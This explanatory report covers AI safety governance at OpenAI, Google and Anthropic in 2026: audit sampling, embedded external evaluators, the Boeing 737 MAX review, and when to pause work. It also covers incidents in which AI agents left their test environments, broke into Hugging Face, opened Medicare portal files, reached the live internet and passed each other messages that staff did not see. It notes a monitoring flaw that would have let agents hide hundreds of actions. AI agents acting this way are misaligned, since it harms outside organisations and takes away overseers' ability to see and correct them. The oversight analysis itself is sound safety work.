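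Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said it had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The three dispute the company's account and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and wrote that talking to METR had been his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

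Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, but the case shows a benefit and a risk of working close to research. The three say they had warned colleagues that new model designs might make AI systems harder to understand and control. They could raise this early because they worked where people discussed such designs, as Chen had promised. The same access made them possible sources of a leak, and their employer could end it in an afternoon. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, their remaining colleagues may not know them. Some might then avoid outside evaluators altogether, even though helping those evaluators may be part of their job.

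On 8 October the researchers addressed a letter to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. Unlike Glaese's organisation, this committee is independent of research. Under the safety framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the board can reverse a decision by the company's leaders. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body below the board, reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations, but the leaders may decide without it.

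In the process OpenAI described in November, the board committee oversees the company's judgements about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and those judgements "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That wording doesn't specify which judgements the group will see. The committee has a great deal of power to refuse, but most of what it knows about a particular training run must come from staff who work under research leadership. If OpenAI wants the committee to be more than a final formality, some of those staff need a way to contact it while they are still employed at the company.

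### Google moves its responsibility staff away from its models

Google, by contrast, announced internally in late August that about 90 people who assess the risks of its AI would move from Google DeepMind, which develops its Gemini models, to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. These staff test models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers and study how chatbots affect users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) places the move in early September.

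Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says some of them feared losing access to the Gemini developers' work, and with it the ability to ask the right research questions. They also expected their research to become less independent. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products.

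The worry about access is expected when a team moves further away. The worry about independence is more surprising, since distance is supposed to help with that. But in global affairs, the team has left the laboratory that wants to release Gemini for a division that wants regulators and the public to think well of Google, and an alarming result about biological weapons would be unwelcome there too. The crude calculation at the start therefore overrated distant teams. It assumed that a team gains freedom to act as it moves away, but a team can lose knowledge by moving and only exchange one kind of dependence for another.

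Google has used the opposite argument itself. In 2024 it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind, so that they would be closer to where it builds and scales its models. Earlier that year, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, it had been restructuring Responsible Innovation, a small ethics review team that already sat in global affairs and had just lost its leader. Both reasons can be sincere, but neither announcement mentions evidence that the previous location had worked badly, so it is hard to know what Google has learned from its moves.

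The 2026 move is also part of a larger change. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that Google was gradually absorbing the laboratory and that power was shifting from London to the head office in California (*How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Outsiders can learn little from DeepMind's safety framework about who now decides on a Gemini release. An earlier version named three councils that would review such matters, but Stelling and colleagues note that the later version refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

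Management tried to answer the staff's concerns. According to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), which cites Quartz, Google's Helen King gave assurances about the team's work, its access to DeepMind, its computing power, its headcount and its freedom to publish outside the company. These cover much of what a company should provide under the EU's code, and if Google keeps to them, the team's move out of DeepMind may matter less than the staff fear.

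The assurance about access will probably be the hardest to keep, because it can be broken without anyone intending to. The team may keep every login it had and still miss the meeting where someone mentions a strange test result. Google could watch for this by recording how many days before each launch the team received the model, how often developers turned down the team's requests, and how many of its concerns led to a change. If the team starts receiving models later than it did inside DeepMind, Google would have a reason to move at least some of the 90 people back.

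## Checking what the centre is told

If Google does record how early its responsibility team receives each model, someone still has to check the dates, because the developers who supply them may have the most to lose if the record looks bad. Most reports that reach a central safety team have the same weakness. The team lacks the knowledge to verify everything, but it can choose some components to audit, examining them directly and comparing the results with what the local teams reported.

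### What a sample can find

Suppose a share *p* of a company's training environments breaks a rule, for example by letting the grader see the model's reasoning. If an auditor picks *n* environments at random and always recognises the fault, the chance that she finds at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 2% of the environments are faulty, 50 checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one of them, and she needs 149 for a 95% chance. Those 149 checks work about as well in a company with 100,000 environments as in one with 2,000, which is why auditing appeals to a centre that cannot know everything. Auditing also gives local teams a reason to keep all their environments in order, since they can't tell which ones she will pick.

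Rare faults are much harder to find. If only one environment in 1,000 is faulty, she needs 2,995 checks for the same 95% chance.

The formula also holds only if she recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises one in four, her chance of finding at least one in 149 checks falls from 95% to 53%. If a scorer accepts a shortcut that only its author would understand, she may not recognise the fault, and more checks won't help. A company can measure part of this problem by planting known faults, though it can't plant kinds of fault that nobody has thought of. If it plants 20 and she finds five, it can estimate that she recognises about a quarter of faults of that kind.

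Faults that lie between components are even harder to find. Suppose a company has 200 components, and the only danger comes from one pair of them, such as a model's access to email and a loosely written scorer. A random sample of 149 components will include both about 55% of the time, but an auditor who compares each component only with its own rules will pass both. She could examine pairs instead, but there are 19,900 of them, and a random sample of 149 pairs would include the dangerous one less than 1% of the time. She would probably do better to follow one model or one user's request through every team that handles it, since this takes her across the boundaries where such faults occur.

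She can also sample only from items that somebody has listed. An exception that an engineer opened for a software update and never closed is unlikely to be in any inventory.

### Auditors inside the company

Schuett, who proposed the three lines of defence for AI companies, argues separately for the third line, internal audit, in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023). He expects an audit team to find practices that don't work. Employees could also take concerns to the team, and having one would show outsiders that the company follows good corporate practice.

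Schuett acknowledges that internal audit costs money and slows work down, and that there is little empirical evidence for its benefits. Its value depends largely on whether the auditors are able and willing to find fault.

Auditors often depend on the people they audit for explanations, which is a serious problem when they can't check what they are told. If an auditor notices that the data team's filter skipped 300 files and an engineer tells her they were duplicates, she can check. If an evaluator tells her that a strange transcript is normal for this kind of model, she may have to take the evaluator's word for it. Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors who face complicated work tend to check an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself. A safety auditor could confirm that every training environment has a signed review form without learning whether any of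 the reviewers understood what they signed.

The head of the central team can depend less on what teams tell her by asking for the raw transcripts, putting the same question to two people separately, or asking the teams that use a component as well as the team that built it. A company can also lend her an engineer from a similar team who has no stake in the answer.

A checker can sometimes find a weakness without knowing the work in detail, because the weakness is in the argument. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own earlier research had also shown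 how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Raising these objections takes some expertise, but not an engineer's knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

### Delegated checking at Boeing

Official reviews of the Boeing 737 MAX show how a checker can lose track of one function. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from one sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

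Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, but only if the wings met the air at a steep angle while the aircraft was under high g-forces. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A fault in a single angle sensor could now make MCAS move the tail about four times as far as the original design allowed, even in ordinary flight.

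The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA describing the change to MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training told the investigators that they did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, with limited use, so the FAA had not given it special attention.

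The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation authorities, also found that nobody had updated the certification documents to reflect the changes, and that the documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Information about MCAS was so scattered that its implications were hard to see. The FAA had the formal right to refuse certification, but the documents it had described an earlier version of MCAS.

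People at Boeing knew some of what the FAA did not. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its assessment that pilots would respond within about four seconds. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the pilot's result, and none of them reported it to the agency. Their position may help to explain this, since they represented the FAA but were paid by Boeing. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure.

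The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) also found a gap between components. When Boeing tested how pilots would react, it simulated the unwanted movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that would cause it. A real sensor failure would set off several other alarms at the same time, dividing the pilots' attention.

A random sample of Boeing's documents could easily have missed this, because most of them were presumably correct. The FAA needed to hear that the design had changed since it was assessed. An AI company can make its approvals lapse when a component's powers change. If a team let an agent run commands without confirmation, for example, the approval would lapse until somebody repeated the safety assessment. The local team shouldn't decide alone which changes are large enough to trigger this, since it may honestly mistake an important change for a small one.

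### Why outside assessors want to work inside

Outside evaluators of AI models have mostly tested what companies gave them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given testers of its o3 model early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies went further and shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies supplied this information themselves and approved what METR could disclose.

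Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks that tests of finished models come too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside its developer long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the developer's monitors cover every use of it. A tester who receives only the model can't check those procedures.

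A small pilot at OpenAI suggests that working inside does help. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They had access to code, documentation and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several vulnerabilities that OpenAI's own teams had apparently missed, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

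The terms were strict, however. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI has told them that it fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. A central safety team should watch for the same gap in its own audits, because a team's report that it has fixed a fault also needs checking.

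### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises their work, based on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the terms that thezvi quotes.

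| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and some researchers, for four months | Two reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform | Some of what it learns, although its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
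| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Checkpoints, attempts from training and testing, and monitoring records from that run | Its findings |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents and some researchers, for six weeks | Its findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI |

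OpenAI may remove confidential information before any of the assessors publish. METR can set its own priorities within the RL run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on another, wider assessment of monitoring. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to look at more models and how test results affect release decisions.

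Apollo's work has the clearest structure. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will study whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke them to try.
- They have not tried during internal use.
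- Somebody could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended verifying or refuting a developer's claims in this way. The approach resembles a safety case in which an outsider tests the evidence. One clear example would refute the third claim, but, as with OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, finding none would not rule out rare ones.

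### Who may talk to the assessors

The assessors cannot speak freely with OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News, citing TechCrunch) says that Apollo can talk only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo may suggest names. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) says that the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation if somebody else at OpenAI approaches them.

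Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or may know only part of the story. Disclosing a refusal also puts some pressure on the company, but perhaps not much. Suppose one in ten of the statements that Apollo wants to publish would damage OpenAI, and the company refuses 90% of those and 20% of the harmless ones, on grounds of confidentiality. The share of refusals that hide something damaging is

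$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.2}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

A reader who learns of one refusal would then have some reason to worry, but could not conclude that anything was wrong.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may also withhold information during the work because sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or damaging to its intellectual property.

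Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read staff discussions on Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, although Altman had already promised far more. Thezvi welcomes the collaborations but adds that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

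OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak with employees not on the approved list, and that assessors have a way to obtain statements from the company about things they learn informally.

The list of approved staff probably weakens the assessment more than the missing access to Slack does, because it prevents assessors from choosing interviewees at random. If 2% of the people who worked on a training run know about a serious problem, an assessor who interviews 50 of them at random has a 64% chance of meeting at least one. If OpenAI chooses the 50, nobody can calculate the chance. Even a manager with nothing to hide, asked for people who understand monitoring, would naturally name those who built the monitors, and not the engineer in another department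 who noticed last month that one of her jobs wasn't being logged. OpenAI could answer much of this objection by letting assessors draw names from a list of everybody who worked on the run, and recording its reason whenever it excludes someone.

The company has a legitimate interest in keeping some things secret, since evaluators who also work with its competitors could reveal them by accident. The July pilot also shows that assessors can find real faults under tight restrictions, but its two researchers were examining a defined system whose code they could read. Discovering a problem that nobody has described is harder, and that is when assessors most need conversations the company has not arranged.

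The dispute was still unresolved in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to reach a firm conclusion on some of its four claims. Its right to explain what it could not assess would then matter, because a short report without that explanation might look reassuring.

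### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October how it would carry out its own pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

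An employee who notices something odd can therefore tell METR, whereas at OpenAI the assessors would first have to contact the company. The two companies' rules on publication are more alike. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

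This is much nearer to what both companies promised, but so far only METR has it. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval.

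Excluding model architecture could matter for safety. If somebody at Anthropic gave a warning about new designs, like the one the three dismissed researchers say they gave at OpenAI, METR would have trouble checking it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share architectural information, after internal approval, if the stakes justify it, so Anthropic decides when METR needs to know.

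For the same reason, the METR team works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. METR now has staff at both companies and could be well placed to notice a hazard they share, as Irregular could have been with the misconfigured tests. But its staff at OpenAI presumably won't hear what it finds at Anthropic unless METR publishes it.

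Evaluators may also not be fully independent. Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no financial or operational dependence on the company, but Anthropic and OpenAI each choose who reviews them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it is unpaid. Goodfire may have a further reason. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

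Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get larger teams with decades of experience behind them, and that six people can't audit a frontier AI laboratory. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with documents.

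Sampling answers part of this objection. If one person can check one training environment in a day, six people can complete 149 checks in about 25 working days, which gives them a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of environments, however large the company is. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, they would need about two working years. Both estimates assume that the assessors would recognise the fault and that it lies within a single environment. Six assessors can therefore tell the public a lot about common failures, but Krell is right about rare ones and about hazards that involve several teams. Anthropic's own staff are more likely to come across those, so it is very important that they can talk to METR without needing permission.

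### What the law requires

Both companies let in outside assessors voluntarily. OpenAI links its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, but the accord is not a law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 does not itself require an independent audit, so a developer could apparently meet the disclosure duty by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

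## Stopping work when something goes wrong

Outside assessors may need weeks or months to reach a conclusion, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in about two and a half days. A company therefore also needs people who can stop work immediately. A local engineer may be the first to see a problem, while the central team can stop several teams at once. Researchers who study accidents have disagreed since the 1980s about how an organisation should divide authority in an emergency.

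### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorts hazardous systems by two properties. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When a part fails, people can see what has happened, even if they can't stop the damage from spreading. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads quickly to another. A chemical plant has both properties, partly because it may use waste heat from one stage to heat another.

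When parts interact unexpectedly, the people on the spot have to investigate and improvise, because nobody at the centre could have written instructions in advance. When trouble spreads fast, there is no time to improvise, and everybody has to follow a central plan immediately. An organisation that runs a system with both properties would have to train the same people to improvise and to obey. Perrow thought that such systems would sooner or later have accidents whatever their operators did. He called these normal accidents because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often. He concluded that society should abandon some systems, including existing nuclear power plants.

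AI development seems to have both properties. Habits spread from one training task to unrelated ones, and agents can act much faster than people can read their logs. But the Hugging Face breach may not have been a normal accident. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow reserves the term for accidents that happen even though everyone tries very hard to play safe, so he excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the breach that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If so, people at the company already knew of a precaution that might have helped.

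### Authority that moves to whoever knows

La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, replied to Perrow that some organisations are both centralised and decentralised. Their examples included air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which they thought had remarkably few accidents for such dangerous work. In quiet periods, people there followed rank and procedure. When work became hectic, authority passed to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, even someone junior. In emergencies the organisation had foreseen, everyone had a rehearsed role. *Organizing for Reliability* likewise describes separate authority structures for normal, high-tempo and emergency times. On the carriers, even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flight operations without asking anybody, and his officers did not punish him if he was wrong.

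Sagan (1993) compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety*, a study of how the American military handled nuclear weapons, and found many more close calls than the optimistic theory would suggest. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault meant that the alarm sounded as the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The danger came from a safety device, and it ended because an officer who knew the facts drove onto the runway just in time and signalled to the pilots to stop. Sagan also doubted that organisations learn reliably from such events, because people who fear blame hide their mistakes.

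*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) objects that the organisations in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and left enough space between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert flights. The people in these organisations also understood nearly every technical aspect of their work. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or remove its last protection, and at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. An AI company is closer to the shuttle in this respect, so it can't simply copy the carriers.

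Dulac and colleagues also consider Perrow too pessimistic. The only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity, but engineers can also loosen the coupling. Perrow came close to this view himself in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), which recommended splitting such systems into units joined by monitored links, even though this is less efficient. For an AI company, that means isolating jobs from each other and from the internet, which gives people more time to understand a problem before it spreads.

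Authority to stop is also easier to delegate than authority to act. The sailor who can suspend a launch can't order one. A company could likewise let anyone stop a job but require the centre's agreement to restart it. Someone with local knowledge could then stop the job immediately, and the centre would have time to think before agreeing to restart it. This works as long as stopping is safe, which it usually is for a training run but may not be for an agent halfway through repairing a live system.

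### How long the knowledge took to travel

Someone also has to notice a problem before they can stop the work causing it. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face had evidence of the intrusion and OpenAI had records of its agents' actions, but it took days for anyone to connect the two. A faster way to stop jobs would not have helped OpenAI during the attack, because it didn't know its agents were attacking anyone.

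There had been earlier signs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had been leaving each other messages for months without staff knowing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier RL training, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

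OpenAI took much longer to learn of another incident. On 18 June, one of its agents opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. If OpenAI had found out on the day, it would have had 23 days to act before the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping work in June might have prevented that attack, or at least led somebody to look at what other agents were doing.

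The last part of the delay, between OpenAI's discovery and its message to the government, lasted at least ten days and perhaps as many as 40. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish the facts. But the portal's operators can best judge what the files contained and whether anybody could misuse them, and they can't start until they know which files to examine. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

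By August, OpenAI had a rule intended to shorten the delay inside the company. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system brings up something worrying. If the system thinks an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Applied to an attack of about 60 hours, this would leave the agents roughly

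$$\frac{0.5+0.5}{60}\approx 1.7\%$$

of the time they had in July. The calculation assumes that the monitor notices the attack at once, which is the hardest part.

The rule makes stopping the default, so a team that is unsure doesn't have to persuade an executive to stop. Like the carriers, it gives authority to the people nearest the evidence. However, OpenAI pages three teams, and each could wait for another to act. Making one named person on each shift responsible for pausing would be safer.

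In the next incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the live internet. OpenAI seems to have stopped the run the same day, which suggests that information was already spreading faster. One case can't prove that the new monitoring would catch a subtler incident. The incident also shows that the safeguards OpenAI had added over the summer did not contain every agent.

### The pauses of 2026

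OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026 without an order from a court or regulator. The table lists the stops connected with the summer's incidents and the one in September.

| Company | What it stopped | How long the stop lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools with internet access | It restored a limited route for running code fairly quickly, but many jobs were still waiting on 18 August |
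| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | First the affected run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, but it abandoned training of the model involved |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | External cybersecurity evaluations and its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments |

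The July stop was broad because OpenAI could not yet tell which jobs were safe. It then examined them one at a time, and some resumed under new controls while others needed changes first. The August stops also had a cause separate from the breach. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. In the August announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we" took these steps and did not identify the person or committee that decided.

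OpenAI had a more specific reason for stopping in September. In its safety case for the training run, it had assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company said the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls. It first stopped the affected run, then decided to stop the rest until it had closed the gap and tested the system by attacking it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. Eleven days earlier was 20 September, the day of the incident, so the wider pause may have been slightly shorter.

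That condition for restarting is better than a fixed number of days, because waiting doesn't fix anything by itself. But OpenAI alone judged whether it had met the condition. It named its four embedded assessors only in November, and their published terms don't give them a say in when a stop may end.

Anthropic halted the evaluations after it discovered that models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests. This removed the immediate danger, but Anthropic learned less about its models' hacking skills while the halt lasted. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) notes that in February Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause. It still stopped some work when it found a problem. These pauses don't show whether it would stop work on a whole frontier model while its competitors continued, which is a much harder question.

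### California's lawsuit

A court could also order a company to stop. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and asked the court to forbid the practices named in the lawsuit. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety, obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up.

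No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company itself reported the 80 cases, which are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI told NPR that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

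The number is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. "Lost control" might cover anything from one unapproved web request to an attack on another company. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also find more cases than one that doesn't. But if staff knew of many of the 80 cases when they happened, somebody should ask why those cases did not lead to a broader stop before July. If staff found most of them afterwards, the problem was again that they learned of them late.

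Lawsuits are too slow to contain an incident, but they can change what companies do beforehand. California sued 126 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, and a ruling will take longer. The state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, or only $200,000 per defendant if the court counted each of 80 cases once. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalty.

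### Stopping everything or stopping one job

When one job goes wrong, the centre has to decide whether to stop the others too. Suppose *q* is the chance that another job has the same gap, *r* the chance that a job with the gap causes serious harm on a given day, *H* the cost of that harm, and *c* the cost of stopping the job for a day. If stopping it prevents the harm, it is worth doing when

$$q\,r\,H>c, \quad\text{or}\quad q>\frac{c}{r\,H}.$$

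If *c* is $50,000, *r* is one in 1,000 and *H* is $1 billion (all invented figures), the centre should stop any job with more than a 5% chance of having the gap. This threshold doesn't depend on how many jobs the company runs, as long as their risks and costs simply add up, because stopping 200 jobs costs 200 times as much as stopping one but also prevents 200 times as much expected harm.

How many jobs to stop depends on whether they share the weakness. If they all depend on the same network controls, an escape from one is strong evidence that the rest are vulnerable too, and the centre should stop them all. If an engineer opened an exception for only one job, stopping that job may be enough. Immediately after an incident, nobody may know whether the weakness is shared. It then makes sense to stop jobs broadly and restart each one once somebody has checked it and brought *q* below 5%, much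 as OpenAI did in July.

The people who run a job can often estimate *q* better than the centre can, but they shouldn't be the only ones with the right to stop it. Suppose they bear the full cost of stopping but only a tenth of the harm. They would stop the job only if *q* were above 50%. At 20% or 40% they would keep it running, even though the company as a whole should stop it. The centre can ask them for the evidence behind their estimate and keep its own right to stop the job.

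*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI introduced a central service for stopping research jobs, because these jobs are decentralised and change too often for the safeguard to be built into each one.

Stopping only the affected run can leave undiscovered faults in place. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws, which it then repaired. If it had stopped only the affected run, it might have kept training other models behind the flawed defences. The search also helped people outside the company. The developers of a widely used data compression program had corrected a mistake in February, before anyone knew that it was a security hole, but they released the corrected version only after OpenAI told them about the danger.

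A broad stop can also miss risky work, because somebody has to define what it covers. OpenAI's September pause, for example, applied to its "most capable models". A weaker model in a badly isolated environment could still do harm, and the local team would be more likely than the central team to know about that environment. People working on jobs that a broad stop doesn't cover therefore still need to be able to stop those jobs.

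Broad stops are expensive, and OpenAI says its new security requirements caused great cost and delay to frontier research. But a pause should be judged on more than the time it takes. Eleven days are about 3% of a year, while OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. These figures measure different things, so they can't establish which is cheaper overall. Still, a company willing to pay for constant monitoring could probably also afford an occasional short pause, unless losing a few days to a competitor costs it far more than the idle machines.

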